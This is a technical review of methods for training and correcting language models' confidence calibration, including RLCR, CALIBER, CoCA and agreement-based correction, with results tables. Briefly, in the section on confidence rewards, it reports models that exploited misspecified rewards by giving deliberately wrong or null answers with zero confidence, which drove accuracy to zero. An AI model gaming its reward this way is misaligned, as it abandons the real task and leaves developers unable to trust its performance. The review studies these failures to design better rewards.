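However, Yoon and colleagues found that calibration on factual questions can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Their models could answer about half or more of the questions, whereas every model that Mei and colleagues tested got less than 40% of SimpleQA right. The two studies' results may differ because of this gap in difficulty and because the studies asked for confidence in different formats. Similar differences may explain why Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues got different results on factual questions.

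The content of the reasoning probably affects calibration more than its length does. Yoon and colleagues found that removing exploration and backtracking from a chain of reasoning worsened calibration, although accuracy stayed the same. Mei and colleagues found a related effect when they asked models for five guesses with a confidence for each. This lowered the calibration error of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini with little change in accuracy, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less accurate and worse calibrated. An effort setting only changes how much a model may write. The extra tokens are more likely to help calibration if the model uses them to test other answers than if it only elaborates on its first idea.

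## Can models be trained to stay calibrated on unfamiliar tasks?

Training a model to state calibrated confidence usually improves its calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but large errors remain. In most of the experiments below, calibration error on these tasks was still between 0.1 and 0.3, often several times the error on the training tasks.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers and ignores stated confidence, so the most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on both.

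### A reward that includes confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

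p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which is still higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose that on the planet question, Jupiter has a 0.7 chance of being right and Saturn a 0.2 chance. The expected reward is 0.49 for "Jupiter, 70%", 0.04 for "Saturn, 20%", and 0.40 for "Jupiter, 100%".

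The reward for being right is essential. With the squared penalty alone, answering "Jupiter" has an expected reward of at most −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic penalty can cause the same failure even with the reward for right answers. At q = p, the expected reward becomes

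p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with zero confidence. A genuine attempt scores higher on average only if p is above about 0.65. A larger reward for right answers lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues compared logarithmic and squared penalties in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown mix of five options and predicted the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never right. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. The one trained with the squared penalty got 34% right, with an ECE of 0.02. However, the prompt had pointed out the −1 option. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version was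 only slightly less accurate than RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%) and slightly worse calibrated (ECE of 0.07 against 0.03).

### RLCR on trained and untrained tasks

The main experiments started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the ordinary version's answers. The columns for untrained tasks average results from six tests for the HotpotQA versions and five for the mathematics versions.

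| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, trained | ECE, trained | Accuracy, untrained | ECE, untrained | AUROC, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RL with judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
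| Mathematics | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary RL with judge | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On tasks outside their training data, models trained with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) had roughly half the calibration error of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their confidence scores also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably. But after training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model's expected calibration error was seven times as high on other tasks as on HotpotQA.

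The results for individual tests suggest that this is because the model's average confidence barely adjusted to the difficulty of a new test. The HotpotQA version got 12% of SimpleQA's obscure facts right, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of CommonsenseQA right, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a rise of 15 points while accuracy rose by 79. On TriviaQA, where accuracy was 61%, ECE was only 0.06. RLCR had removed the general overconfidence, but the model was well calibrated mainly on tests where its accuracy happened to be close to its usual confidence.

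The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had a much better ECE on CommonsenseQA, at 0.09, but only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. Its AUROC there was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on untrained tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

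Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reran RLCR on mathematics and got similar results. On six tests the models weren't trained on, ECE after RLCR was 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, against 0.50 and 0.48 after ordinary reinforcement learning. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got only 52% of mathematics questions right after RLCR, compared with 59% after ordinary training. The derivation above shows which behavior earns the most reward, but not that training will produce it.

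The paper's own variant, RL-ARC, reduced ECE on the untrained tests to 0.16 and 0.17. It also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. Training penalizes this confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalizes the gap between it and the model's confidence in the answer when the answer is right. Together, these penalties mean the model scores best by stating a confidence slightly below p, the probability that the answer is correct. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from generally lower confidence, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUROC did not change.

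### A study in which the Brier-based reward failed

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (March 2026), Jenane, Walha and colleagues reported a much worse result for a Brier-based reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search-engine questions, then tested it on school math problems from GSM8K.

Their alternative replaces the right-or-wrong outcome with a target based on how much the model's answers vary. The researchers sample several answers to each question and convert each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculate an entropy from the similarities between these lists. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 4, or about 1.39, if four answers have nothing in common. To convert each entropy into a probability of being wrong, they fit an S-shaped curve to graded answers. The closer the model's stated uncertainty is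 to that probability, the higher its reward.

| Method | ECE, trained tasks | AUROC, trained tasks | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| No training, with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier-based reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based targets | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The conflict with RLCR is smaller than it looks. RLCR was well calibrated on average across untrained tasks, but its ECE on GSM8K after HotpotQA training was 0.20, against 0.22 for the base model. In both studies, training on factual questions with a Brier-based reward did little to improve calibration on school mathematics.

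The training also differed. Jenane and colleagues fixed the answers in advance, rewarded only the stated uncertainty and trained a small set of added weights, whereas RLCR trains the whole model to answer and state its confidence together. In a test closer to the 2026 setup, Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. On tasks it wasn't trained on, this model had an ECE of 0.25, against 0.21 for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.57, against 0.68. Training confidence separately from answers therefore seems to weaken the method, though not enough to explain an ECE of 0.33. The Brier-trained model in the 2026 study was also poorly calibrated on its own training tasks, so it may have been a weak version of the method.

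The 3.2% result for entropy-based targets is impressive, but it comes from one model and one unfamiliar test. Both trained models ranked the GSM8K answers equally well, so the advantage comes entirely from how high or low their stated confidence was. RLCR's result on TriviaQA shows that confidence levels can match accuracy on a single test by luck. The study does not report accuracy on GSM8K, so readers cannot check whether giving every answer the same confidence would have worked as well.

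There is still a good reason to try entropy-based targets, because a single right-or-wrong outcome is a noisy guide to a probability, while entropy across several samples gives a graded measure. But like the targets that Steyvers and colleagues used, they cannot distinguish a consistent error from a consistent right answer.

### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (June 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if that particular attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 5 of 8 attempts succeed, the first target is 0.625 for all eight, while the second is 1 for five of them and 0 for three.

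Training both confidence estimates from the start failed. The algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same question, but the target for the estimate made before reasoning is the same for every attempt, so that estimate collapsed to a handful of values. The researchers therefore trained it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

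Both models were trained only on mathematics. The table shows the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering. All methods were retrained under the same conditions.

| Test | Ordinary RL, 7B | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | Ordinary RL, 30B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
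| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

On TriviaQA, both models' Brier scores (0.173 and 0.170, where lower is better) were much better than the 0.23 to 0.25 they would have got by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence. On GPQA, the larger model beat that baseline and the smaller one did slightly worse.

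Calibration was weakest on SimpleQA, where the models got about 5% of answers right but the smaller model stated roughly 35% confidence and the larger 45%. Always stating 5% would have given a better Brier score, about 0.05, than their 0.163 and 0.214. For the larger model, a rival method that blends the two targets into one confidence figure had a lower ECE (0.374) but ranked answers less well.

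The researchers swapped the targets to test whether matching them to the timing matters. The smaller model's ECE on mathematics hardly changed, but both models' ECE rose on the three unfamiliar tests. On SimpleQA, for example, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.296 to 0.529. A developer who checked only mathematics would have missed the difference. The training schedule also differed between the two versions of the larger model, which may explain part of the difference.

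### Probes and outside judges that fail to transfer

Another approach takes less compute: it leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate predictor of whether the model will succeed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, tested two such predictors on Qwen2.5 models: a probe and a separate small language model that receives only the question. Both learned from a fixed record of the model's successes and failures in mathematics.

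The researchers compared them with their own method, CoCA, which trains the model itself to state confidence before answering. Its target is the current success rate on each question, so it changes as the model improves. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Predictor | ECE, mathematics | ECE, code | ECE, facts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
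| Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Outside model | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The model solved 77% of the coding problems, so an ECE of 0.71 means that the probe gave it an average chance of success of about 6%. This was the probe's worst result. Its ECE on code was 0.27 and 0.37 for two smaller models. Li and colleagues suggest that predictors trained on a fixed record learn superficial signs of difficulty, which would explain why both predictors ranked mathematics problems well and coding problems poorly.

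CoCA transferred better to code, but its ECE on factual questions was worse than the probe's. Its performance also depends on rewarding the confidence figure only for calibration and the answer only for correctness. Applying both rewards to the whole response lowered AUROC on code from 0.74 to 0.52 but hardly changed AUROC on mathematics. The CALIBER comparison used a simplified CoCA without this separation, which may be why its AUROC was close to 0.5 on several tests.

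### Corrections after training

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards, for example with temperature scaling. Most such corrections need graded answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (April 2026) instead uses agreement between two answers to each of a few hundred ungraded questions.

For each question, the researchers record the first answer's confidence score and whether the second answer agrees with it. They then fit a step function that never decreases as the score rises. If the two answers agree in 70 of 100 cases where the score is near 0.9, the function maps 0.9 to 0.70. A single pair of answers gives little information about its question, but the agreement rate over many questions estimates average output consistency. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to answer each new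 question only once.

The score can be the token probability or the output of a small classifier trained to predict agreement. The classifier can use another model to process the text of the question and response, so the method also works for closed models. Across 36 model-test combinations without distribution shift, average ECE was 0.197 for raw token probability, 0.069 after correction and 0.083 with the learned score. A comparable correction using graded answers reached 0.051.

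The researchers then fitted the correction on one set of questions and tested it on another. Some shifts changed the language of the mathematics problems, for example from Romance languages to other languages. Others stayed within mathematics or question answering but changed the dataset. The table gives average ECE. The last column shows, for comparison, a method that takes a lot of computation because it samples 100 answers to every test question.

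| Shift | Token probability | Corrected token probability | Learned score, corrected | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The correction still worked well when the language changed. When the shift was between mathematics datasets, even the learned score was barely better than raw token probability, and its ECE was about twice its value of 0.046 without a shift.

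A correction loses its guarantee under a shift because it records a relation between scores and outcomes that the new questions may not share. Let g(u) be the success rate at score u on the old questions. On new questions, the error at that score is

|P_new(right | score = u) − g(u)|.

The correction still works on new questions if they change only how common each score is, because the success rate at each score stays the same. When that success rate changes, the corrected scores are wrong. In the earlier example, correcting 0.9 to 0.75 left an error of 25 points when only half of those answers were right. Adding more questions of the old kind would not reduce this error, because they only measure the old success rate more precisely.

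The agreement-based method has a mathematical guarantee that its error shrinks as the number of questions grows, whatever the score. But the guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same population, and it covers agreement with the model's own answers, not correctness. The bound on the error also shrinks slowly, roughly with the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions.

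Some miscalibration may be easier to prevent than to correct. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration was best early in fine-tuning and worsened with later training, which added little accuracy.

### Cost, access and size of the shift

The ECE figures in this table come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Effect on accuracy | Shift tested | ECE after the shift |
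|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Model weights, 15,000–20,000 questions with known answers | Usually within 2 points of ordinary RL, with larger losses in some tests | Between factual questions, science and mathematics | 0.21–0.25 on average |
| Entropy-based targets | Model weights, 18,000 questions, several samples of each | None, because the answers are fixed | Trivia to school mathematics | 0.03 on one test |
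| CALIBER | Model weights, 30,000 mathematics problems | Within 2 points of ordinary RL | Mathematics to science and facts | 0.03–0.40 |
| CoCA (7B) | Model weights, mathematics problems with known answers | Up to 4 points below ordinary RL | Mathematics to code and facts | 0.16–0.26 |
| Agreement-based correction | Two answers to each of 400 ungraded questions | None | Between languages or similar datasets | 0.08–0.16 |

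Agreement-based correction needs by far the least compute and is the only method here that works without access to the model's weights, but it was tested on the mildest shifts. Moving from one set of short factual questions to another is a much smaller change than moving from mathematics to obscure facts.

RLCR's effect on accuracy can also change under a shift. In the CALIBER comparison, the larger model's accuracy on mathematics was almost the same after RLCR as after ordinary training, but its accuracy on GPQA was 43% after RLCR and 60% after ordinary training.

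The methods also differ in how much text the model has to generate for each question. On tasks outside their training, RLCR's responses averaged 300 tokens with the written analysis and 179 without it, compared with 142 for ordinary reinforcement learning. CoCA gives its confidence within about ten tokens, while RLCR took 840 on mathematics problems because it had to answer first. Getting the confidence early is useful mainly when a system uses it to decide whether to attempt the question or pass it to a stronger model, because otherwise the model will generate the answer anyway.

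If a developer knows what the new task will be, refitting a correction on a few hundred questions from it is probably a better first step than retraining. The agreement-based method doesn't require graded answers, but it will still miss errors that the model makes consistently. Training matters more when users may ask about anything, because the developer then has no sample of the new questions to use for fitting a correction.
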